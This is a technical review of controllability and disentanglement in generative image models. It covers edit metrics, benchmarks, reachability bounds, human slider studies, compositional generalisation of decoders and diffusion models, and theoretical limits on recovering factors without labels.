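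Researchers measure effectiveness by using a predictor trained on real images to estimate the intended factor in the edited image, then comparing the estimate with the requested value. They measure composition by applying an edit that requests no change, *v*′ = *v*, and checking how far the output is from the original, often after repeating the edit several times.

Minimality means that an edit changes little besides its target. It resembles restrictiveness, the formal requirement that changing one factor's code does not change the other factors. A companion requirement, consistency, is that a factor stays fixed as long as its own code does. A common measure of minimality is Counterfactual Latent Divergence (CLD), which compares distances in a latent space. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) explains that the edited image should move far enough from its old class, but no farther than real members of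 the new class.

No single test is enough to measure control. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image can't edit anything, yet gets perfect scores for composition and for reversibility, which measures whether undoing an edit restores the original. Some tests also don't suit every generator. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* leaves out the composition test because it is ill-defined for diffusion models with guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the requested values.

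### A benchmark of counterfactual images

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which has several layers of latent variables. All three receive the known factor values as inputs. The table below shows their results on MorphoMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with controlled thickness and brightness. Lower is better in every column except the share of correct digits.

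| Model | Composition error, 1 cycle | Composition error, 10 cycles | Thickness error after changing thickness | Correct digit after changing digit | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 2.60 | 7.70 | 0.109 | 77.5% | 0.268 |
| HVAE | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.086 | 97.2% | 0.272 |
| GAN | 3.81 | 11.70 | 0.228 | 45.1% | 0.286 |

The HVAE is clearly the best of the three models on every measure except CLD, where their scores are similar. The GAN's composition error after one cycle is almost nine times the HVAE's, so CLD seems to be a weak test of how much of the original a model preserves.

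The effectiveness predictors can also reveal side effects. After changing the brightness, which shouldn't affect thickness, the HVAE's thickness error was 0.224, compared with 0.117 after changing the digit. Some of this error may come from the predictor, because brightness edits create combinations of thickness and brightness that are rare in its training data.

Control was harder for faces, which the researchers tested using a causal graph of age, gender, beard and baldness. They scored the requested attribute with F1, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The HVAE scored 0.949 for gender, 0.654 for age, 0.611 for baldness and 0.441 for beards. Baldness probably scored low because few people in the training photographs were bald. The graph also affects what counts as a side effect. For example, turning a bearded man into a woman should remove the beard, so that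 change is not a side effect.

The face experiments also revealed a failure that scores on the code would not detect. At first the HVAE did not use the attributes it received, even though they were already separate and correctly labelled. Melistas and colleagues had to add a training step that penalised edited images without the requested attribute. Even then, the model failed when they raised the resolution from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 pixels. Realistic images do not guarantee control either. Under the larger graph, the GAN produced the edited faces closest to real photographs, but it often changed the person's identity and the background.

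### Reachability, controllability and calibration

Many people control generators with written prompts and never see a latent code. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measure this kind of control with ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. A dialogue begins in a state *x*₀, such as an opening prompt. The user sends inputs *u*, and a measuring function turns the model's output at turn *t* into a value *y*ₜ, such as the formality of a text or the number of objects in an image. The reachable set is

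*R*(*x*₀) = {*y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ give *y*ₜ = *y*}

A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting state. Calibration, a separate property, means that the output matches the request, so a user who asks for three cars gets three. These definitions would also apply to a slider in a latent space.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers estimate the reachable set from random samples. They divide the possible values into *N* bins and ignore any bin whose probability is below *p*. To find all the remaining bins with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

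*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

samples. The reasoning is short. A bin with probability at least *p* escapes *m* independent draws with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of missing any of the *N* bins is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the second term. For a formality score from 0 to 1 in ten bins, with *p* and δ both 0.05, the bound is 104 samples. In a check with one language model, about 40 would have been enough.

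Controllability requires this for many starting states. The researchers relax "every state" to a share of at least 1 − α, sample *k* states and keep the values that all of them reached. They need

*k* ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error in the resulting set and δ_C the allowed chance of exceeding it. All *k* reachable sets must also be right at once, so each needs more samples. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, one workable choice is 64 starting states with 198 dialogues each, or about 12,700 dialogues.

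The bound makes no assumptions about the model's internals, but it depends on how the researcher samples the inputs. A value that only one unusual prompt can produce will count as unreachable. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different set of prompts, starting states or measurements.

The first language task was to write a text with a requested formality. After each attempt, an automated user told the model the requested formality, the actual formality, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. With instructions alone, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could reach the full range of formality within five turns. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

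Performance on one task didn't predict performance on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B reached 80% of the requested string lengths from 1 to 10 characters and 61% of the requested average word lengths. Qwen3-4B reached only 7% of those average word lengths, often writing stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B was usually right when asked for an odd or even number, but it failed the controllability test because its answers depended on the opening prompt.

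For images, the researchers asked for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.52 objects, although its counts rose and fell with the number requested (correlation above 0.9). FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so a user who wanted a particular level would have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

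Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the starting prompt. In their tests, larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range. But without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.33 expected from random answers. This was the largest language model they tested, so the figures may not hold for the much larger systems now in commercial use.

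### People at the sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use a latent code. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and a slider for each coordinate, and tries to turn the first image into the second. The program counts a task as complete when the images are similar enough, and lets the participant skip it after a set time.

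In the first large experiment, participants used three five-coordinate models for each of two datasets. The datasets were dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. The models were a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a model that used the true factors as its coordinates. Fifteen people did the task on each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Tasks completed |
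|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

Completion rises with the scores, which is good evidence that they capture something useful, but the match is only approximate. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, yet participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard to use as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors. One participant noticed that two of the dSprites sliders moved the shape diagonally, so the VAE had mixed horizontal and vertical position. Even with perfectly disentangled sliders, participants left a quarter of the dSprites tasks unfinished.

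A simpler test would have missed these differences. The researchers also ran this test, showing people an image and asking whether one coordinate was low, medium or high, with example images for comparison. On Sinelines, people answered correctly 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did.

For handwritten digits, which have no complete list of true factors, completion was 38% with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with the β-TCVAE, a variant of the β-VAE. The best model, at 73%, was trained with labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate control, so people could choose the digit first and then adjust the style. These figures probably overstate completion for the harder models, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the seven tasks. They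 kept 88% of participants for a ten-coordinate version of the best model but only 42% for a ten-coordinate autoencoder.

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) gave 138 people a similar task with photorealistic faces and between one and ten sliders. The sliders followed the main directions of variation that GANSpace finds. More sliders made the task harder and required more actions, so adding a control makes a system harder to use even when it makes new images possible. Some sliders had a strip of preview images showing what each position would do. The previews made people's movements more purposeful, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate.

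### Reconstruction and disentanglement

Chen and colleagues traced part of the β-VAE's loss of reconstruction quality to its penalty. Averaged over the data, the Kullback–Leibler term splits into three parts:

*I*(*z*; *x*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ ∏ⱼ *q*(*z*ⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ))

The β-VAE multiplies three penalty terms by β. The first is the information the code carries about the image. The second, the total correlation, measures how strongly the coordinates depend on each other. The third keeps each coordinate close to its reference distribution. Because β also multiplies the first term, the β-VAE penalises information that the decoder needs. The β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β. In experiments, it reached higher MIG scores than the β-VAE while fitting the data better.

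*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (July 2026) suggests that reconstruction and disentanglement conflict less directly in newer models. Rasal, Kori and colleagues trained a small diffusion autoencoder 25 times on computer-drawn scenes, changing only the random seeds, and tracked both measures throughout training. In this model, an encoder supplies tokens to a diffusion model that rebuilds the image. The runs fell into groups of 13 and 12. One group learned to reconstruct quickly and disentangled less, while the other improved more gradually on both. By the end, the groups were similar in reconstruction but not in disentanglement.

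The groups formed early. Disentanglement after about a fifth of training correlated with the final value at 0.52 to 0.83, depending on the score. The clear split between groups disappeared when the researchers used a better-trained image compressor, but final scores still ranged from 0.634 to 0.951 for DCI disentanglement and from 0.133 to 0.569 for MIG.

Their explanation is that skip connections pass fine detail from the early layers of the diffusion network to the late ones, so the network can reconstruct an image without organising the factors in the code. To test this, the researchers removed the connections in a larger model and kept the same loss weighting. The reconstruction error rose from 0.0020 to 0.1573. MIG rose slightly, from 0.399 to 0.439, but DCI disentanglement fell from 0.932 to 0.905, so removing the connections did not reliably improve disentanglement by itself. It helped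 more with a training schedule that starts with a narrow range of noise levels and gradually widens it. With that schedule, removing the connections raised DCI from 0.853 to 0.942 and MIG from 0.299 to 0.548, though reconstruction was still poor.

The final method, SteeringDRL, weakens the shortcuts at the start of training instead of removing them, and uses the same schedule. On the computer-drawn scenes, its DCI score was 0.926 (standard deviation between runs 0.043), compared with 0.828 (0.099) for the original model. Changing only the original model's loss weighting gave 0.932 (0.077), so SteeringDRL's main gain here was more consistent scores between runs. On MPI3D-toy, the version with ten tokens scored slightly lower than the original model, at 0.602 against 0.627.

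Rasal and colleagues could tell good runs from bad ones because their datasets list the true factors. Ordinary photographs come with no such list, and a developer who compared runs by reconstruction quality would have little reason to prefer one over another.

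## Does control extend to new combinations of factors?

Changing one factor while keeping the rest often requires a combination that no training image contains. For example, a generator trained on red triangles and blue squares should be able to draw a blue triangle if it has learned colour and shape separately. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to describe a common hope for disentangled codes. This ability matters because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with ten values each give a million combinations but only 60 values to learn.

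### Recombination, interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose the training data contain sevens rotated by up to 45 degrees and all other digits rotated by up to 75. Drawing a seven at 60 degrees is recombination, since sevens and 60-degree digits both occur in training but never together. Interpolation means generating a value between those in the training data, such as 40 degrees when the nearest training angles are 30 and 45. Extrapolation means generating a value beyond them, such as 90 degrees.

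*Learning by Analogy* (2025) formally defines recombination for text-to-image models. Let Ω_supp be the set of concept combinations in the training data, and suppose the model produces the right distribution of images for each of them. The model generalises compositionally if it also does so for every combination in a strictly larger set, Ω_comp. A single extra combination would meet this definition, so results depend heavily on which combinations the researchers hold out, and how many.

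### Early tests of encoders and decoders

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), one of the largest early studies, tested only the encoder, which reads the factors from an image. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, some with labels and some without. They used dSprites, Shapes3D, artificially varied celebrity faces, and the MPI3D photographs of objects on a robot arm. They trained each model on about 30% of the images. The held-out images contained new combinations of factor values, values between those used in training, or values beyond them.

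The models were worse on held-out images than on a random test set, and the drop was largest on the MPI3D photographs. Recombination and interpolation partly worked on Shapes3D, perhaps because the floor, wall and object always occupy the same parts of the image. When only one factor was out of range, the models still estimated the others well, but their estimates of that factor moved towards the training average. If the training sizes averaged 3 and the true size was 6, a typical model would estimate a size between the two.

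In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained simple predictors to read the factors from a model's code, using few labels, and tested them on new combinations. More disentangled codes tended to give somewhat better predictions (a correlation of 0.63), but pushing harder for disentanglement by raising β in a β-VAE made predictions worse. Features from the layers just before or after the code often worked better than the code itself.

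Montero and colleagues tested whether disentangled models can generate new combinations of factors. Their model received two images and an instruction to copy one factor from the second into the first, a task that strongly encourages it to encode factors separately. The typical models they present were highly disentangled. In dSprites, the researchers removed all squares on the right half of the image from the training data, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. When asked for a square on the right, the models put the shape in the correct place but often drew an ellipse. In Shapes3D, the researchers removed pill-shaped objects in blue, purple and similar colours. When asked for these, the models got the colour right but drew a sphere.

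The encoder also contributed to the failure by giving the unseen images codes close to those of training images. This happened even when the researchers trained an encoder directly on the true factor values. A generator that edits existing images can therefore fail at the encoding step.

### Why some combinations are easy

The same kind of model succeeded when the missing combinations were of floor colour and wall colour. Montero and colleagues explain that these factors control different pixels, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same ones. A little algebra shows why this helps. If every pixel depends on either *c* or *s* but not both, the image is a sum of two parts, *g*(*c*, *s*) = *g*₁(*c*) + *g*₂(*s*), and so

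*g*(*c*₂, *s*₂) = *g*(*c*₁, *s*₂) + *g*(*c*₂, *s*₁) − *g*(*c*₁, *s*₁)

Three familiar images then determine the fourth. The formula fails for shape and position. Adding an image of a heart on the right to one of a square on the left, then subtracting one of a heart on the left, gives a heart on the right and some debris on the left instead of a square on the right.

The type of decoder matters too. A spatial broadcast decoder copies the code to every pixel and adds that pixel's coordinates. Montero and colleagues trained a model with this decoder on images of a single circle that was never in the middle of the image. They found that the encoder still gave correct codes to circles in the middle. The model failed again when the images showed either a triangle or a square and the training data had no squares in the middle.

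### One bright spot

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a decoder without an encoder. The decoder receives the correct coordinates *x* and *y* through separate inputs and must draw a grey 28-by-28-pixel image with one blurred spot at that position. The training set has no spots in one square region, which is in the middle of the image in some experiments and in a corner in others. Every value of *x* and every value of *y* still occurs in training, so a spot inside the region is a new combination of familiar values.

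The task has a simple solution. Apart from a constant, the intensity of the spot at the pixel in column *u* and row *v* is

exp(−(*u* − *x*)²/2σ²) · exp(−(*v* − *y*)²/2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. The first term describes a vertical stripe at *x* and the second a horizontal stripe at *y*. A decoder could draw any spot by drawing two stripes and keeping only the place where they cross.

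The decoders didn't learn this. When the requested position was well inside the held-out region, they drew several spots lined up with the requested column or row. The researchers tried several ways of writing the coordinates, from two plain numbers to two lists of 28 entries, each with a single 1 in the right place. They also tried both fully connected and convolutional networks. All of these decoders failed in the held-out region, although some drew acceptable spots near its edge, where the spots overlap with training examples.

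Liang and colleagues found that the output was close to a sum of memorised images:

*D*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *D*(*x*, *ȳ*) + *D*(*x̄*, *y*)

Here *D* is the decoder, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the coordinate codes in the training data. The first term superposes training spots from the right column, and the second superposes spots from the right row. The researchers describe the same behaviour with a similarity rule:

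*K* = κ_x + κ_y − κ_xκ_y

κ_x is 1 if two spots have the same *x* and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for *y*. *K* is therefore 1 if either coordinate matches. For a request at (14, 14), the rule treats a training spot at (14, 3) as a full match. Drawing a single spot requires both coordinates to match, which is the product κ_xκ_y alone.

### Where the coordinates mix

To find out what happens inside the decoder, the researchers measured how each layer's activity responds to small changes in *x* and *y*. The Jacobian *J* is a table of these responses, with one column for each coordinate. From it they computed *M* = *J*ᵀ*J* and the score

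*F* = 1 − |*M*_xy| / (*M*_xx + *M*_yy)

*M*_xx and *M*_yy measure how strongly the activity responds to each coordinate, and *M*_xy measures how much the two responses overlap. *F* is 1 if *x* and *y* change the activity in perpendicular directions and 0.5 if they change it in exactly the same way. A second measure, the square root of the determinant of *M*, shows how much a layer stretches or squeezes each small patch of positions. The researchers also tested how well a linear predictor could recover *x* and *y* from each layer.

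The score and the linear predictions both got gradually worse from the first layer to the last, and the stretching became very uneven, especially in the held-out region. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training data. The coordinates fill a complete square, but the training images have a hole where the missing spots would be. To map the square onto these images, the layers warp the space of positions and mix coordinates that were separate at the input.

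This explanation fits the convolutional networks, but warping is probably not the only cause. Fully connected networks also failed, although their held-out region was warped in the opposite direction. The researchers also trained a network to rotate a single handwritten 4, leaving out angles between 160 and 200 degrees. Inside the gap, the network produced a cross-fade of the images at 160 and 200 degrees instead of a 4 at the requested angle. Its internal activity showed no significant warping, so a network can blend memorised images even when warping is absent.

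### Making the decoder draw each factor

Liang and colleagues found two remedies, and both make the decoder represent each coordinate as a picture. The first changes the network. Every value of *x* and every value of *y* gets its own table of numbers, *W*, with the same height and width as the image. The researchers write each table as a sum of a few simple patterns:

*W*ᵢⱼ = Σₙ λₙ *v*ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ *u*ⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾

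One penalty favours tables in which only a few weights λₙ are large. Another penalises large variation between entries in the lists *v* and *u*, which makes individual positions harder to memorise. A stripe suits both penalties because it needs only one pattern, and one of its two lists is constant. The trained tables developed bands along the requested row or column, and the network could then draw spots in the held-out region, even when that region was a corner.

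Without penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The first penalty alone reduced the error on new positions only slightly. The second reduced it much more but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

The second remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data, one for each row and column, or 56 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given both coordinates, although the training images contained no crossings. When the training data also included some ordinary spots, all from outside the held-out region, the network learned to keep only the intersection and drew proper spots inside the region.

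Adding stripes to the training images greatly reduced the amount of data needed. With spots alone, the number of images a network needed to place 90% of its outputs correctly grew roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the image width in pixels. With stripes included, it grew in proportion to *N*, using 2*N* stripes and about 7*N* spots. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the number of images needed by about eight with spots alone and by two with the mixed set. For a 28-pixel image, the mixed set would contain about 250 images.

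The remedy is harder to apply to photographs because, although a stripe shows *x* without *y*, no photograph shows a person's age without a face. Liang and colleagues tested their methods only on small artificial images and don't claim that the methods will work everywhere.

### Codes with a vector for each factor

*Vector-based Representation is the Key* reports that models recombine factors much better when each factor is represented by a vector instead of a single number. On Shapes3D, switching to vectors raised accuracy on new combinations from 0.39 to 0.96 for one VAE-based method and from 0.47 to 0.98 for another, β-TCVAE. Performance generally improved as the vectors grew to 32 numbers, then fell slightly at 64. Copying a trained code with one number per factor several times did not help, so the benefit came from training with the larger code.

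This does not necessarily contradict the results of Liang and colleagues, whose decoders failed even with 28 numbers for each coordinate, because the two studies measured different things. The accuracy figures for vectors come from a simple classifier that reads the factors from the code, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so they don't measure whether a decoder can generate the new combination. The missing combinations were also scattered at random over the dataset, so a held-out image usually has similar images in the training set, whereas Liang and colleagues removed a solid block of combinations.

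The gain also doesn't depend on separating the factors better. The β-TCVAE's disentanglement score fell from 0.65 to 0.31 when its accuracy doubled. In another test, the researchers mixed the true factor values with a random invertible matrix. A linear predictor still recovered the values almost perfectly in new combinations, because it could undo the mixing. Vector codes appear to help by preserving more information about each factor. A decoder can use that information, but it still has to learn how to combine shape with position.

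### Results from diffusion models

More recent generators do recombine factors if their training covers enough combinations. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple shapes. As in the spot experiment, each model received the correct value of every factor through a separate input. The table shows the share of correct images when one factor varied at a time.

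| Factor | Training range | Training values | Values in between | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre along each axis | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 100% | not tested | 52.5% |

Interpolation was nearly perfect, but extrapolation was poor and unreliable. Ten models that differed only in their random seeds all drew the training angles accurately. Outside the training range, four of them stayed within 2 degrees on average, while three were off by more than 40. When the requested position was out of range, the models sometimes drew several circles, much like the decoders of Liang and colleagues. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference, and a model about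 14 times larger improved position and counting but not size or rotation.

To test recombination, Sethi and colleagues trained models on 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible pairs of values and tested them on the rest. With position and size, the share of images with the right size rose from 46.3% to 96.0% and then 99.7%. With position and shape, the share with the right shape rose from 12.9% to 54.6% and then 100%. At a fixed number of images, adding new pairs helped, but adding more examples of the same pairs did not. In one series of experiments with colour and shape, accuracy on new pairs was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. The exception was shape and number of objects, where only 10% of the images had the right shapes even with 75% of the pairs in training, mostly because the objects touched and merged.

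One factor can also disrupt another when its value falls outside the training range. In the models of position and size, requesting an unfamiliar position reduced the share of images with the right size from almost 100% to 8.9%, although the sizes were familiar. This leakage occurred even though the two inputs were separate from the start. An unfamiliar size had no effect on position.

The training method also affects recombination. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared models that predict continuous values with MaskGIT, which chooses image pieces from a fixed list. They trained both kinds on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling in a set of celebrity faces. A continuous diffusion model could generate an unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination missing from its training data,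 while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted picture. In tests on simple shapes, they changed one part of the design at a time and traced most of the difference to the continuous output. When they hid each factor's value 10% of the time during training, even the continuous model failed on some new combinations, although it received every value when it generated the images.

### Large image generators

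Large commercial models are harder to test because outsiders don't know which combinations were in their training data. A correct picture of an odd scene may be a new combination or a close copy of a training image. Failures are easier to interpret. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models for specific sizes, positions, angles and numbers of objects. None followed the requested size, and the best one drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

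In *SEDGE* (2026), researchers tested image generators on scenes such as a peacock eating ice cream. Several leading generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and QwenImage, often added stray parts or mixed features of one concept into another. Some peacocks only touched the ice cream, and some suitcases had unwanted wings or birds. The researchers' own model has 1.6 billion parameters and learns which image concepts belong to which words. They report that it followed such requests better than QwenImage, which has 20 billion parameters, and about as well as OpenAI's GPT5.2. These comparisons date from April 2026, so they may underestimate the latest generators.

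According to *RADIANCE* (2026), models omit unusual details because ordinary images are more common in their training data. A model may be able to draw both dolphins and thorns, but nearly all the dolphins it was trained on are smooth. At each denoising step, the familiar dolphin outweighs the rare attribute, and the thorns disappear. A clearer request would not necessarily help, because the user has already named each concept correctly.

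### What the decoder has to supply

Training checks the decoder only on the codes that occur in training. For a decoder that receives known factors, the reconstruction error is

Σ ‖*g*(*c*, *s*) − *x*(*c*, *s*)‖², summed over the training pairs (*c*, *s*)

If the training sevens stop at 45 degrees, the training error doesn't measure how well a decoder draws a seven at 60. One decoder may draw it correctly and another may draw two overlapping sevens, even if both have the same training error and use the same perfectly separated code. The code lets a person request a new combination of a known digit and a known angle, but the picture depends on how the decoder combines them. Developers can make a correct picture more likely by training on more combinations or by building in a suitable rule, such as adding together parts that occupy different pixels or taking the intersection of stripes. To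 choose the right rule, they have to know how the factors interact in the image as well as what the factors are.

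## What information is needed to recover the factors?

Several of these decoders failed even though they received the correct factors as inputs. A model trained on ordinary images has a harder task because it must also find the factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors, however many examples there are. The missing information has to come from assumptions about the data and the model, from labels, or from knowing how some examples are related.

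### Two codes for the same images

In the simplest case, a digit has two factors, its slant *a* and its stroke thickness *b*. Suppose they are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution in suitable units. Rotating these two numbers by 45 degrees gives a new code:

*z*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*b* − *a*)/√2

The joint density of *a* and *b* is proportional to exp(−(*a*² + *b*²)/2), so it depends only on *a*² + *b*². A rotation to new coordinates *z*₁ and *z*₂ leaves this sum unchanged, so *z*₁ and *z*₂ are also independent and standard normal.

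Two generators can use the same decoder *g* with different codes. The first draws *a* and *b* and passes them to *g*. The second draws *z*₁ and *z*₂, computes *a* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, and passes those to *g*. Both produce exactly the same distribution of images, but in the second, raising *z*₁ by 1 increases both the slant and the thickness by 0.71. No number of images can show which code is the true one. Rotating by any other angle, except a multiple of 90 degrees, gives another mixed code that fits equally well.

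The theorem extends this to any number of factors above one and to almost any distribution. Let *f* be a list of *d* independent factors whose distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions *h* such that *h*(*f*) has exactly the same distribution as *f*, while every coordinate of *h*(*f*) depends on every factor:

∂*h*ᵢ/∂*f*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, almost everywhere

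The proof converts the factors to normal variables, rotates them and converts them back:

*h*(*f*) = *U*⁻¹(*N*⁻¹(*A* *N*(*U*(*f*))))

*U* replaces each factor's value with the share of values below it, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. *N* turns these into standard normal numbers. *A* is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so the coordinates of its output are still independent and standard normal. The last two steps restore the original distribution. Every step except *A* works on one coordinate at a time, so *h* mixes all the factors as long as *A* has no zero entries. For example, *A* can be *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *v* is any of the infinitely many vectors of length one with no entry equal to 0 or ±√½.

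The function *h* converts the factors to normal variables before rotating them because rotation changes the shape of most distributions. If two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Instead, *h* converts the point (0.84, 0.50) to the normal values (1, 0), rotates them to (0.71, −0.71), and converts them back to (0.76, 0.24), which is inside the original square.

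Suppose a method finds a code that perfectly separates the factors *f*. If the true factors had been *h*(*f*) instead, the data would have looked the same, so the method would have returned the same code, which would now be entangled. The method must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases. It can still succeed on particular data, but this requires an assumption about the model, so that training settles on a particular code, and an assumption about the data, so that this code is the right one.

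Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had suitable assumptions built in. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, models with a poor penalty setting often scored higher than models with a good one.

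They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and similar measures had no clear relationship with disentanglement. They then tried choosing the best setting on a labelled dataset and using it elsewhere. With a new seed on the same dataset and the same score, this did at least as well as picking a model at random in 80.7% of trials. On a different dataset the figure was 59.3%, and when the score changed too it was 54.9%, little better than chance. The models in that study were small VAEs, but the diffusion autoencoders that Rasal and colleagues trained seven years later still varied widely from seed to seed.

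### When the factors are correlated

A code that mixes independent factors fits the data as well as one that separates them, and when the factors are correlated, the mixed code can fit better. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, but someone editing a picture may want to change one without the other.

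A standard VAE draws its coordinates independently. If one coordinate represented height and another represented foot length, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet much more often than they occur in the data. To prove that this costs likelihood, the researchers compare the true distribution of the factors, *p**(*f*), with the distribution that the model implies, *p*_θ(*f*). Assuming that the model turns factors into images correctly, the mismatch between images equals the mismatch between factors:

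KL(*p**(*x*) ‖ *p*_θ(*x*)) = KL(*p**(*f*) ‖ *p*_θ(*f*))

The factors in a disentangled model are independent, because each depends on its own coordinate and the coordinates are independent. The true factors are dependent, so the divergence is above zero. An entangled model can reduce it to zero if some smooth, invertible map turns the true factors into independent coordinates.

Let height *a* and foot length *b* be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The code

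*z*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√3.8 and *z*₂ = (*a* − *b*)/√0.2

therefore consists of independent standard normal numbers and fits the data perfectly. Raising *z*₁ by 1 increases both height and foot length by 0.97. Raising *z*₂ by 1 increases height by 0.22 and reduces foot length by the same amount. The best disentangled model falls short of this fit by −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.83 nats per image. At a correlation of 0.3 the shortfall is only 0.05 nats, so a weak preference for separate factors might outweigh it.

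The shortfall depends on the code having a fixed, independent distribution. Separating height from foot length would neither help nor hurt a model that could learn a correlated distribution.

Träuble and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training 4,260 models on datasets in which they had correlated one pair of factors. On Shapes3D, they linked object size to viewing angle. In a model trained with the strongest correlation, one coordinate made the object larger while turning the view, and another made small changes in the opposite directions, much as in the example above. They then scored how closely two factors were tied to the same coordinates. For size and angle, the score was 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets,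 with the score rising from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D. Standard disentanglement scores, which cover all the factors together, were not enough to detect the problem.

A few labels can repair such a code after training. The researchers found the two coordinates that mixed size and angle, fitted a linear regression from them to the true values, and replaced the coordinates with its predictions. This amounts to estimating the matrix that undoes the mixing. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. A hundred labels are enough for most of the improvement because a linear map between two pairs of numbers has only six unknowns, including the constants. The correction also seems likely to work for combinations of size and angle missing from the training data. In the model the researchers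 examined closely, images with such combinations received codes that continued the same regular grid.

The linear repair failed when the mixture involved more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A small neural network did better in these cases. Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels for which factor differed. The model compared the two codes, treated the coordinates that differed least as shared, and set those coordinates to the same values for both images. This model often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even with strongly correlated factors.

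### Labels, matched pairs and ranked pairs

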